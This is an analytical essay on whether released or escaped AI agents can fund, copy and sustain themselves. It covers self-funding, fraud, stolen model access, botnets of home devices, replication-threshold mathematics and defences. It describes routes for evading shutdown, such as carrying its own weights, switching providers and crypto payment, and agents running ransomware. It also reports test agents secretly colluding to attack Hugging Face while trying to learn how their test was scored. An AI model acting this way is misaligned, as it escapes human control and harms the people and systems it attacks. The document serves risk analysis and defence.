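A releaser can pay in advance. A $10,000 deposit would run the mostly idle agent for 17 years and the busy one for about 14 months. Nobody would need to manage the payments, but such an agent isn't a viable release because it still depends on its releaser's money. The mostly idle agent would probably stop long before 17 years for another reason, such as the provider withdrawing the model.

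Other releasers will pay without meaning to. The essay mentions users who give an agent a credit card number or leave its browser logged in to a payment service. Someone who loses interest may not notice a small monthly charge, as happens with forgotten subscriptions, so the agent could keep running for months.

### When the agent earns its own money

To outlast its releaser's money, an agent needs an income. Qu and colleagues write the condition like this:

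E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected income over some period, such as a week. The costs on the right are, in order, running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries. In practice, income has to exceed costs, because an agent that only broke even on average would eventually hit a run of bad weeks that used up its savings.

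In the paper's funding loop, customers pay into a cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone who holds the wallet's secret key can spend from it, and no bank checks who they are. The agent uses the money to buy model time and servers from companies that accept cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, as one such company.

Once the agent has saved enough to set up a copy, it rents another server, sends its code and settings there and starts the copy, which then earns its own money and can repeat the process. If each copy cost $720 and the agent had a surplus of $80 a month, it would take nine months to make one. Copies selling the same service would compete for customers, so each one's surplus would probably shrink as they multiplied.

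Qu and colleagues describe copies of an agent that keep all their income, share one wallet with the developer, or pay the developer part of their surplus. They expect developers to prefer the arrangements that pay them. A shared wallet also lets the developer cut off funds to every copy at once by emptying it.

There isn't much evidence that agents can earn enough to support themselves. The Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design, found that leading agents succeeded about 2.5 per cent of the time. If each job paid $200, an agent with that success rate would earn an average of $5 per attempt, enough to run for five hours at a dollar an hour. To cover a month's running costs of $720, it would have to attempt 144 jobs and fail about 140 of them, and a freelance site would probably close its account well before that.

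Agents have improved since 2025, so the success rate is probably higher now. At 25 per cent, the same agent would need about 15 attempts a month to cover its bills, and would fail at 11 of them. A freelancer with that record would struggle to find clients.

Narrower work may suit agents better. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate, it would make more than $720 a month. But the claim comes from a LinkedIn post, apparently by the agent's maker, and the income depended on a platform that could stop paying.

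A contest called build or die tested the idea with real budgets. It gave each agent a starting sum, charged it for every model call and ended its run when the money ran out. The contest's website features an agent called theking, which sold information about crypto tokens at one cent a call. After 26 days it had sold 49 calls to other agents in the contest. At the listed price, that is 49 cents, or about half an hour of running time at a dollar an hour. The site promotes the contest, so the featured agent is presumably one of the better performers.

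Most agents that have raised larger sums did so by issuing crypto tokens. Qu and colleagues consider this source of funding fragile because a platform can change its rules. *Personality Self-Replicators* accepts that some self-funding experiments succeed but says it is very hard to tell the successes from hype. It notes that some people make money from OpenClaw by selling guides on how to do so.

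Qu and colleagues accept that the difficulty of earning money helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agents exist yet. But they argue that an agent can survive on one profitable niche without earning all the time, and that running costs are falling. That is true, but falling costs help everybody's agents. A released agent has to compete with agents whose owners fix the agents' mistakes, deal with complaints and switch to better models, and those owners can undercut it in any niche worth having.

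### When other people pay through fraud

A released agent could fund itself through fraud, which doesn't depend on satisfied customers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined business email scams in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). In these scams, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to send money. METR estimated that agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5 per cent of that market. It thought they could use shell companies to get past identity checks on chip buyers, or buy gaming graphics cards in shops, and hide the hardware in many small clusters. METR found no decisive barrier to any of this.

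An income of $200 million a year would keep about 23,000 agents running at $720 a month each. But the 5 per cent is an assumption. Criminal gangs already compete for the same victims and can use AI too, and banks and companies change their checks as scams change. Spending the money may also be harder than stealing it, because possible victims far outnumber the companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power.

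METR was unsure how important the threat would be, partly because rogue agents might never get loose. That reason applies less to open-weight models, which people can release on purpose. An agent that only has to keep running doesn't need 5 per cent of any market. One successful scam worth $10,000 would pay for more than a year at $720 a month, if the agent could collect and spend the money.

Agents have begun to commit extortion. Shivam's *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape* describes a 2026 case that the security company Sysdig named JADEPUFFER. An agent got into a server through an unpatched flaw, found passwords that led it to a second one, encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and left a note demanding Bitcoin. It then wiped whole databases, which gave the victim little reason to pay. The agent had also arranged to connect to its handlers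 every 30 minutes, so they presumably controlled the wallet. The case is good evidence that an agent can carry out the attack, but weaker evidence that it can earn enough this way to keep itself running.

An agent might not even need to buy computing power. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic's researchers on the possibility of "a model that scams people for compute credits".

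A releaser might not intend any of this. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent told only to earn money could start doing illegal work if it found that this paid better. They expect safety training to make this less likely but not rule it out.

### When the agent runs on stolen AI

In the summer of 2026, Symantec put a decoy on the internet that looked like an unprotected AI service. The operators of an attack tool mistook it for a working model and sent it their full instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). The instructions were to find new targets, break into common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners on victims' machines. The model could take up to 100,000 steps without asking anyone, in a mode the operators called "Skynet".

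At one step every 30 seconds, 100,000 steps would take about five weeks, and at a dollar an hour the model would cost about $830. The owner of the hijacked service would pay that, while the operators would stay anonymous and avoid being banned by a provider. Some of the 74 tools searched for more leaked keys and open services. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes Symantec's conclusion that the design was meant to sustain itself, "with each compromise capable of funding the next".

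Symantec captured a plan, but the decoy carried out none of it. Nobody has published a count of victims, so it isn't clear how well the tool works. It also had operators, who would presumably collect the cryptocurrency, so it is a case of misuse of a controlled agent, not a rogue release. The hijacked model only does the planning. The tool's own software does the scanning and breaking in, and it needs a machine to run on, though that machine can be small and cheap. Someone could copy the design, start it and walk away.

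Unprotected AI services are easy to find. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026) reports that the security firms SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, in 130 countries. About half could carry out actions as well as produce text. Ollama doesn't require a password by default. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* (2026) describes an attacker who installed an automated attack agent called Strix on a hijacked server and aimed it at another target, which Infobae identifies as a French auction site.

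Stolen access to commercial models can be worth far more than one agent needs. GajShield's *attackers steal metr api key and consume ai credits worth about 600000* describes the theft of an API key from METR, which had studied rogue replication. The thieves used about $600,000 of AI credits, enough to run one agent for 69 years at $720 a month. An owner who sees a bill like that will cancel the key. An agent that used $48 a month from a large company's account might go unnoticed for much longer.

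An agent with a little money could also buy stolen access to computing power instead of stealing it itself. According to Infobae, the security firm Pillar Security found an underground seller offering access to more than 30 AI providers at far below the normal price, payable in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

### What hijacked home devices could run

The owner of a stolen account can close it, but no single owner could shut down an agent running on thousands of hijacked home devices, and the householders would pay for the electricity. In tests by Zhou and Freeman's team at Anthropic, the only model that could complete the whole copying process was too large for such devices. The team also measured how much computing power the devices could supply.

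The researchers bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each and spread one of Google's Gemma models across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), so a reply of 500 tokens would take 21 minutes. The University of Toronto worm made hundreds of calls to its model for each machine it attacked. At the boxes' speed, 300 replies of 500 tokens would take four and a half days.

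Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that a fleet about the size of Kimwolf, the botnet of hijacked television boxes, could hold about 133,000 copies of the model. The fleet would have at most the combined computing power of about 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU. Kimwolf has about two million devices, so that is one copy for every 15 devices, the same ratio as in the test with the television boxes.

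More than 3,000 copies would therefore share the power of one H100. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, renting 40 H100s would cost less than $58,000 a month, or about three cents for each hijacked device. Nobody would build such a fleet to save money on computing, but an agent that can't pay at all may be able to keep running slowly on three cents' worth of somebody else's computing power.

The copies' computing power probably isn't enough to earn much. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* reports a suggestion that a replicator could cover its costs by selling its computing power on a freelancing site. Few customers would wait 21 minutes for a short answer when an ordinary provider takes seconds. The copies could take jobs with no deadline, but their small model would compete with much better ones.

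The fleet also has to be assembled first. In Anthropic's tests, the smaller model took 28 to 51 hours to get a model running on a device and the larger one took 71 to 150, according to Volný. Kimwolf's human operators gathered their devices with conventional malware and worked to keep them. The Hacker News' *Kimwolf Botnet Hijacks 1.8 Million Android TVs, Launches Large-Scale DDoS Attacks* (2025) reports that unknown parties took down the botnet's control addresses at least three times in December 2025, and that the operators moved to an address system on the Ethereum blockchain. An unattended agent would have to make such repairs itself while running at 0.39 tokens a second.

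### Hosting that nobody controls

Even an agent with money has to rent a computer, and hosting companies can refuse to serve it. A project called Moltbunker claimed to solve this with a network on which agents could run and copy themselves "without centralized gatekeepers". *Personality Self-Replicators* says it is probably a crypto scam that will never work. In early 2026 the project had almost no following on GitHub and no working demonstration online. The essay still considers it plausible that someone will build a working version within about a year.

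A working version would make an agent harder to switch off, but the agent would still need money. People who host strangers' agents on their machines will want payment, and they may charge more than an ordinary host because they risk trouble over what the agents do. An agent that pays a provider for model access could still lose its account. To avoid depending on a provider, it would need its own copy of the model weights and a network of people with suitable GPUs to spare.

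### Launching and lasting

Money is no longer much of a limit on launching an agent. If a releaser can start one on a free server or a computer they already own, lower prices would lead to few additional releases. Money still limits people who want to run a terabyte-sized model on chips they rent themselves, which costs thousands of dollars a month.

Money still limits how long most agents can run. An agent funded by its releaser stops when the payments do, and nobody has shown that an unsupervised agent can cover its costs for months by honest work. That may change, since a cheap agent needs only $48 a month, prices are falling, and agents are becoming more capable.

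An agent that steals access to models doesn't need a budget if it can keep finding unprotected ones faster than their owners secure them. Few people who release an agent out of curiosity would tell it to steal, and many would be alarmed if it did. So although people with mild motives may launch most agents, the ones most likely to keep running after their releasers' money runs out will probably be those released by the smaller group willing to break the law and any that turn to crime on their own. Requiring a password on Ollama by default would probably do more to stop those agents than a rise in the price of GPUs.

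## Whether a harmless release and a dangerous one differ in kind

Harmless and dangerous releases could differ only in degree. An agent that runs for months on somebody's forgotten subscription and one that spreads through thousands of hijacked machines would then be points on the same scale. Every improvement in models would make all releases slightly more dangerous, and each additional person releasing an agent would add slightly to the risk. Alternatively, there could be a threshold below which nearly every release dies out, so even a thousand willing people would leave nothing running. Above that threshold, a release can grow by itself, and three willing people might be enough.

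### What can switch an agent off

The simplest rogue agent runs on its owner's account and makes no copies. The owner, the hosting company and the model provider can each shut it down in one step. Even if ten thousand people released such agents, none of the agents would create another.

An agent can also copy only its instructions and files. In a harmless example from *Personality Self-Replicators*, a woman called Alice tells her OpenClaw agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, the agent uses her hosting account to rent a second server, installs OpenClaw from its public page and uploads the few text files that set it apart from other OpenClaw agents. The upload takes about a second, and the essay treats the other technical steps as trivial for current models. Alice asked for this copy and pays for it. Copying becomes a problem when nobody is watching the copies, or when the agent makes them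 without being asked.

These agents depend on a company to run their model, so the company can cut them off. The essay lists three more ways to stop them. Hosts can close the servers, payment companies can block the money, and security specialists can exploit flaws in the agent software. An agent can get around each of these by changing providers, using crypto tokens or moving to a host that ignores complaints. Somebody also has to notice the agent, and one that does no visible harm looks like any other web application that calls a language model.

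A provider that learns to recognise an agent can stop every copy that relies on its model at once, however fast the copies are spreading. Early in 2026 the essay's author thought only a few providers had models good enough for long-running agents, and put the chance of serious harm from self-copying agents that year below 20 per cent. Provider bans become less effective as open-weight models improve, because many companies rent out the same model and an agent banned by one can switch to another.

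A self-replicating agent that carries its own model weights can run without a provider. Anthropic's researchers wrote of such agents on household devices that "there's no centralized point to shut off", according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Defenders would have to clean the infected machines one by one or fix the weaknesses that let the agent spread. On devices with little computing power, though, the agents tested so far could spread only with the help of a model running on another machine.

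How far an agent spreads depends on its replication number, R, not on how hard it is to switch off. An agent that carries its own weights might never make a working copy, while one that rents its model might make hundreds.

### How R decides whether a release dies out

If each copy makes R copies on average, one release leads to an average of R copies in the next generation, R² in the one after, and so on. When R is below 1, the copies eventually die out, and the expected total, counting the original, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). That total is two at R = 0.5 and ten at R = 0.9.

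If R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the family can grow until it runs short of suitable machines or defenders bring R down. It can still die out early by chance, for example if someone deletes the original before it has copied itself. The family dies out only if every copy the original made also has a family that dies out. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent events, then the chance of dying out, f, is given by f = e^(−R(1 − f)). At R = 1.65, f is 0.33, so one release has a 67 per cent chance of taking hold.

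R is roughly the number of times a copy tries to replicate in its lifetime multiplied by its chance of success each time. The table assumes five attempts, which is an invented figure. The success rates come from Palisade's laboratory tests, except for one that is invented to show what happens when R is just above 1.

| Success per attempt | R | Average copies in all, with the original | Chance that one release takes hold | Chance that at least one of three does |
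|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (Qwen3.5-122B, worst stage) | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B, best stage) | 0.95 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 21% (invented) | 1.05 | No limit | 9% | 26% |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 1.65 | No limit | 67% | 96% |

The dividing line is a success rate of 20 per cent, or one in five attempts. Going from 19 to 21 per cent is a tiny gain in skill, but families always die out at the lower rate and sometimes survive at the higher one.

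When R is close to 1, it is hard to tell a harmless release from a dangerous one from the outside, because a family that will end after 20 copies looks the same for a while as one that will keep growing. The number of releases also matters near this threshold, since at R = 1.01 a single release has only about a 2 per cent chance of taking hold, and it would take about 35 releases to reach an even chance that at least one does.

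These figures aren't a forecast, because real targets are harder than Palisade's and real defenders remove copies. If success against real targets were a tenth of the best laboratory rate in the table, five attempts would give an R of 0.165 and about 1.2 copies in all. The five attempts are also a guess, and a copy that lasted long enough to make 17 would pass the line even at a 6 per cent success rate. So a laboratory success rate isn't enough to tell which side of the line a release would fall on without some estimate of how long copies last outside the laboratory.

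The Poisson assumption also gives a generous estimate of a release's chance of taking hold. If every copy faces a constant risk of removal, some will last a long time and make many copies while others make none. Even if the average is still 1.65, a single release then takes hold only 39 per cent of the time, and at least one of three does so 78 per cent of the time. Taking hold also doesn't mean taking over the internet, because at R = 1.65 growth stops once the worm has infected, or defenders have fixed, about two-fifths of the machines it can use.

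### What the line does to motive

At R = 0.3, a thousand releases produce about 1,430 copies in total, and eventually all of them stop. Ten thousand releases produce ten times as many, and those also stop. The main limit is therefore whether copies survive, so having more people motivated to release agents changes little.

At R = 1.65, three releases are almost enough for at least one to take hold, and the next 997 raise the chance by less than four percentage points. More motivated people therefore change little in this case too, this time because so few are needed. Motive could be the limit here only if almost nobody able to make such a release wanted to, but three willing people are not hard to find if curiosity also counts as a motive. Amodei's point that a rare motive has to appear only once applies here, and more strongly to agents that copy themselves than to weapons that go off once.

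On 2 November 1988, a single graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program onto the early internet. Edwards (2026) reports in *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next* that it infected roughly 10 per cent of all connected computers within 24 hours and crashed systems at Harvard, Stanford, NASA and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It got in through flaws that administrators knew about but hadn't bothered to patch. Edwards writes that Morris did not intend to cause damage.

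Morris's intentions had no effect on R, which depended on his code and the state of other people's computers. The case is an imperfect guide to agents, because the worm was ordinary code with no model to run and the internet of 1988 was poorly defended. But it does show that someone who means no harm can cross the threshold between a harmless release and a dangerous one without knowing where it is.

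The line between a harmless release and a dangerous one also moves as security changes. Between 1998 and 2005 lone hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems, according to Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI report. Better security has since made that much harder, but new attack code can quickly make it easier again. They think the main technical obstacle to a major worm is writing "elite exploits", which spread without anyone clicking on anything, give an attacker extensive control of a machine, and work against widely used software. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months other people had used them in two of the most damaging worms on record. The leak sharply raised R for anyone who could adapt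 the code.

R can change after a release. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, copies that inherited notes from earlier attempts did better than their predecessors, with success rising from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent in later ones. If success outside the laboratory improved by the same proportion, an agent that started at R = 0.6 would reach about 1.1. But a family with an R of 0.6 averages only two or three copies in all, so most would die out before they had learned much. More releases would give more chances for one family to last long enough, so a large number of motivated people could matter even when R starts below 1.

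*Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that selection will work in a similar way on agents that copy only their files. An agent changes whenever it edits those files, and the versions that spread best become the most common. How much this matters depends on whether the first versions survive, and the essay's author noted in reply to a reader that many evolutionary lineages go extinct.

### A threshold in the number of agents

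All of this assumes that each copy works alone. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents used a message board to share discoveries while attacking outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) work out how such cooperation could affect a population of released agents.

The model starts with agents that don't cooperate. In each interval, every agent tries to add more agents. It succeeds with probability q, and each success adds κ (kappa) agents on average. The population also loses a fraction μ (mu) of its members to shutdowns, spent budgets or cancelled access. It grows if κq is greater than μ, or equivalently if R = κq/μ is above 1. Starting with more agents doesn't change this, because gains and losses both rise in proportion to the population, so if R is below 1, a hundred agents will dwindle just as one would.

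Crawley and Tanaka then let all N agents work on one shared attempt. If it succeeds, the way in is open to everyone and each member adds κ agents on average. They treat the attempt as a search through branching options, in which each further level costs several times as much as the last and solves a constant share of the cases still unsolved. The chance of success is then:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

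Here p_ref is the success rate that testers measured with a group of N_ref agents, and β is the gain from collaboration. Each time the group doubles, the chance of failure falls by the same proportion.

In their illustration, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10 per cent of the time. The population needs 20 per cent to replace its losses, so R is 0.5 and a population of that size would die out. β is only 0.035, so doubling the group to 32 raises success only to about 12 per cent. But success keeps rising as the group grows, and at about 463 agents it reaches 20 per cent and R reaches 1. Above that number the population grows, and each new agent makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, even though the individual agents are no more capable than before.

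Some animal populations decline if they fall below a critical size because their members need one another. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

The threshold is very sensitive to β, which hardly anyone has measured. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of exploiting known software flaws and found β values between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. They had data for only three group sizes (1, 4 and 16 agents), and the test didn't involve adding agents to a population. With the other figures in the illustration unchanged, the threshold is about 1,780 agents when β is 0.025 and about 88 when it is 0.069.

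Several of the model's assumptions also make growth easier. Computers and stolen accounts never run short, and a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. The second assumption seems the most doubtful, because 463 agents attacking the same target would be much more conspicuous than one. Crawley and Tanaka say that the loss rate could rise with population size, but they don't test that case. They do test the assumption that useful work grows in proportion to the population. If work levels off because the agents share a bottleneck, the threshold in one example rises to about 550, and with a low enough β there is no threshold and every population declines. If agents in large populations interfere with one another, the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

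Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any existing population is near a threshold. They call their model a toy, meant to make the assumptions explicit. It does show that a safe result for a small group may not hold for a large one if agents gain from cooperating. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results on hacking-related tasks cover groups of at most 16.

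### Whether the threshold favours people with money

If starting with a large group matters, whoever can pay for one has an advantage. At the dollar an hour used earlier for a rented model, 463 agents cost about $11,000 a day or $78,000 a week. Few hobbyists would spend that, but criminal gangs, companies and governments could. A sensible releaser would also want far more than 463, because in Crawley and Tanaka's illustration R is only about 1.1 with 1,000 agents and 1.4 with 10,000. Running 10,000 agents would cost $240,000 a day until they found computing power of their own.

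That would partly undo the effect of cheap open-weight models. Anyone could still release an agent, but only a well-funded releaser could start above the threshold, so the number of curious people with one agent each would hardly matter.

There are at least two ways round the cost. One is theft, as when thieves used METR's stolen API key to run up enough credit to pay for 463 agents for more than seven weeks. The other is for many small releases to join up. If 463 strangers each released an agent, the agents would count as one population if they shared what they learned, and popular agent software could connect them without any of the strangers planning it. The number of motivated people would then matter a great deal, but only if the agents cooperated. Agents from many owners already post on Moltbook, but that takes far less cooperation than breaking into computers together.

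Better models would also shrink the advantage. If the 16 agents in the illustration succeeded 15 per cent of the time instead of 10, the threshold would drop from 463 agents to about 90, which would cost roughly $2,200 a day. At 20 per cent, 16 agents would be enough.

### Defences that lower R

Defenders have to bring R below 1 and keep it there, which doesn't require catching every copy. The best measurement of how well this can work on household devices comes from a study of Mirai, malware that spreads between cameras, routers and similar devices, often by trying default passwords. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with a European internet provider that had several million customers, and randomly assigned 123 customers with infected devices to three groups. The provider quarantined 40 of them, blocking all but 41 approved websites and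 showing them instructions for removing the infection. It emailed another 40 and told the remaining 43 nothing for two weeks.

| Group | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantined | 92% | 26 hours |
| Emailed | 77% | 74 hours |
| Told nothing | 74% | 66 hours |

Anthropic's researchers cite the 92 per cent as a reason to think internet providers could contain AI replicators. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* also reports that among customers who heard nothing, three-quarters of the infections ended without any help. Çetin and colleagues think this is partly because Mirai disappears when someone restarts the device. They couldn't fully explain why so few devices were reinfected. Only 5 per cent of the customers in an earlier part of the study had another infection within five months, although vulnerable devices in their laboratory were reinfected within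 minutes.

The larger effect was on the speed of clean-up. If a copy makes new copies at a steady rate, R is proportional to how long it lasts. Cutting the median infection from 66 hours to 26 would lower R from 1.65 to 0.65, well below the threshold of 1 for sustained spread. But the provider's list of infected addresses covered only about a tenth of the infected machines, and quarantining only that tenth would lower R to about 1.55. These figures are rough because they use medians instead of averages, but they suggest that detection was the weak point in the Mirai clean-up.

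A slow AI replicator would be more likely than Mirai to be cleared from a device before it could spread. In Anthropic's tests, even the faster model needed at least 28 hours to set up a model on one device, so in a quarantined home the replicator would typically be gone before it had finished its first copy. In a home where nobody had noticed it, it would have time for only one or two copies. It would have longer in offices, since the median infection on the same provider's business network, where nobody received a warning, lasted 198 hours. A replicator might also save itself to a device's storage and start again after a restart, which would remove the main reason untreated Mirai infections ended so quickly.

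Quarantine has spread slowly because internet providers have little incentive to pay for it. Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* describes it as effective but costly. Rules for manufacturers also lower R by reducing the number of devices an agent can get into. Britain no longer allows the sale of devices with default passwords, according to NDTV. But old devices will be around for years. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one.

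Whether a partial clean-up is worth doing depends on how the agents spread. If they rely on one another, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, defenders could make the population dwindle by cutting it below its threshold. If each copy has an R above 1 on its own, removing half of them delays growth by only one doubling. A reader of *Personality Self-Replicators* warned that partial removal could be the worst choice, because the surviving copies would be the ones best at escaping, as with bacteria and antibiotics. The essay mentions Emotet, malware that police from eight countries shut down in 2021 by seizing servers and making arrests. It was spreading again within a year.

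### Damage from agents that die out

An agent doesn't have to survive to do harm. MJ Rathbun made no copies, so its R was zero, but it still harmed a stranger.

When each copy of an agent makes fewer than one new copy on average (R < 1), total damage is roughly the number of releases, times 1/(1 − R), times the average damage per copy. At R = 0.3, with an invented average of $100 per copy, 1,000 releases would do about $143,000 of damage and 10,000 would do about $1.43 million. Each additional releaser adds the same amount, so motive and carelessness affect the total damage, though they did not affect whether agents survive. Rules that make operators watch their agents and pay for the damage would therefore reduce this kind of harm, even if they did nothing about agents with R above 1.

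The most expensive worms were also short-lived, although they spread fast. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry, one of the two worms built on the leaked NSA exploits, cost about $1 billion. It spread for seven hours before someone triggered a kill switch that its makers had included by accident. They put the cost of the other, NotPetya, at about $10 billion, although its makers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Worst-case versions of either might have cost around $100 billion. Their main estimate is that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write such exploits with three months' work, expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. This estimate is very uncertain, and the survey behind part of it had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round.

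WannaCry's R was far above 1 for those seven hours, so it is evidence against using survival, but not R, to tell dangerous releases from harmless ones. How fast an agent spreads can matter more than whether it lasts, and the AI replicators in Anthropic's tests are slow. One that doubled every three days would have about a thousand copies after a month, which leaves defenders time to respond if they notice it. A conventional worm with a good exploit could do far more damage in an afternoon, even if it then died out.

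## What recorded cases show about who acts and why

Reports of real incidents are the best evidence of who has released agents and why. Laboratory tests and formulas are only a guide to what released agents could do.

The three views imply different patterns in those reports. If motive is the main limit, capable tools should spread widely while few people use them for releases. If survival is the main limit, there should be many attempted releases, but almost none of the agents should survive. If mild motives are enough, most releasers should be hobbyists, people with something to sell, and careless organisations.

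The tools have spread. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that 1.5 million agents joined Moltbook within a few days. But there would be hardly any rogue agents running if few people wanted to release them, or if most of those released failed to survive. The number of failed attempts would differ between the two cases, but people rarely report an agent that ran for a week and stopped.

### The operation against Taiwan

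In July 2026, attackers used AI agents to attack Taiwanese government systems for four days. Dream, an Israeli security company, learned of the operation from an online archive of nearly 1,400 working files and published its findings on 12 August. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the attackers used open-source models and two free agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw.

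CNN's John Liu reports in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* that the agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and took about 2,500 personnel records. Up to eight agents worked at once, in 12 waves. When one approach failed, they searched vulnerability databases and published research for another. Separate agents rechecked each finding. The agents also scanned government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses.

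The agents got in through ordinary security mistakes. Kevin Surace, head of the security company TokenCore, told SC Media that an interface with no login had exposed employees' names and usernames. The agents then guessed passwords based on employee numbers. These flaws were no harder to exploit than the ones in Palisade's laboratory targets, which security experts had criticized as too easy, but they were in working government systems.

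Nobody has publicly established who the attackers were. The files were in simplified Chinese, which points to operators from mainland China, and the personnel records suggest spying. But Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* that Dream has not linked the campaign to a state or a known group. Taiwan's digital ministry said only that the attack came from overseas. If a government was behind it, lack of motive was probably never the obstacle. Taiwan counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on its key infrastructure in 2025, though that figure presumably includes many trivial probes.

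Amir Becker, Dream's strategy chief, said that such operations used to be limited by people, but that this one used only publicly available components. But Dream also wrote that a system this effective takes more than running a model. Somebody had to adjust the agents to the task, coordinate them and tune how they chose between possible routes. Free components may therefore let one expert do the work of a team without making up for a novice's lack of skill, as the University of Toronto's worm also suggested.

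How much the attackers did by hand is less clear. Dream says the agents adapted without human intervention. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that the ministry described a mixture of manual work and help from agents. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told the reporters that a capable operator must have chosen the victims and set the objective. Dream declined to share its data with them, so outsiders can't easily settle the question. Dream also works for governments on security, so it has something to gain from alarming them.

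An operator in Zhuhai, China, got much less out of similar tools. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the operator had connected Hermes to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and was giving Hermes orders through the messaging app Telegram. In one session in May 2026, the agent looked for servers running the program Langflow, failed to break into them, and decided there were too few to pursue. It switched to n8n, a more widely used program, and sampled about 100 of the 25,209 Chinese systems found in a search. Three had the flaw it needed, but it couldn't find a form it could use without logging in.

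Every attack the agent ran by itself failed. The operator's manual attacks took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 thinks the agent failed narrowly, because looser settings on the targets would have let it in. That may be right, but the operator, a working security researcher, still did better without the agent.

The operators in both cases kept control of their agents, so neither case is a rogue release. They had an obvious reason to do so, since they could use the stolen records only if they still had access to the machine holding them. The people behind the attack tool that Symantec caught also had a use for what it stole. In all three cases, people who had the skill to release an agent and were willing to break the law preferred to keep control of it.

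### Escapes that nobody chose

Some agents have acted outside anyone's control without anyone releasing them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. According to Reuters, the operation went undetected for more than a week.

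This kind of accident makes motive less important in one respect, because a shortage of people who want to release agents doesn't prevent it. The number of accidents depends on how many agents organisations run and how closely they watch them. One company's careless test put as many agents to work on an attack as 700 hobbyists running one each. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames the companies for such incidents, calling it "spectacularly negligent" to give an agent hacking tools and let it run for days unmonitored.

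Motive may still matter for releases of open-weight agents. OpenAI's agents relied on a model that OpenAI controlled, so the company could stop them once it knew what they were doing. To keep running after its owner tried to stop it, an escaped agent would have to find another source of computing power or copy its weights elsewhere, which the AI Security Institute had not seen any model try unprompted. A person who wants a lasting release can tell the agent to do this.

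Open-weight models could make accidents harder to stop. A small company that runs its own copy of a model has no provider watching for odd behaviour, and probably has fewer people of its own to do so than OpenAI. If its agents copied the weights to other machines, switching off the company's machines wouldn't be enough to stop them. OpenAI was running its agents for an ordinary business reason and nobody decided to release anything, so its accident supports the view that carelessness can have the same result as malice.

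### Why there is no confirmed survivor

None of these agents kept itself running without an owner, and in 2026 both Qu and colleagues and Anthropic's researchers thought no agent could yet do so. The absence of recorded cases could mean that few people want such an agent, that it doesn't work yet, or that some exist and nobody has noticed.

The earlier formula can hold all three if it gains one more factor, d, the chance that somebody finds a surviving agent and recognises what it is:

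known survivors = N × m × a × s × d

N × m × a, the number of agents that people have released, is small if few people want to release them. The share that survive, s, is small if the technology isn't ready, and d is small if nobody is looking.

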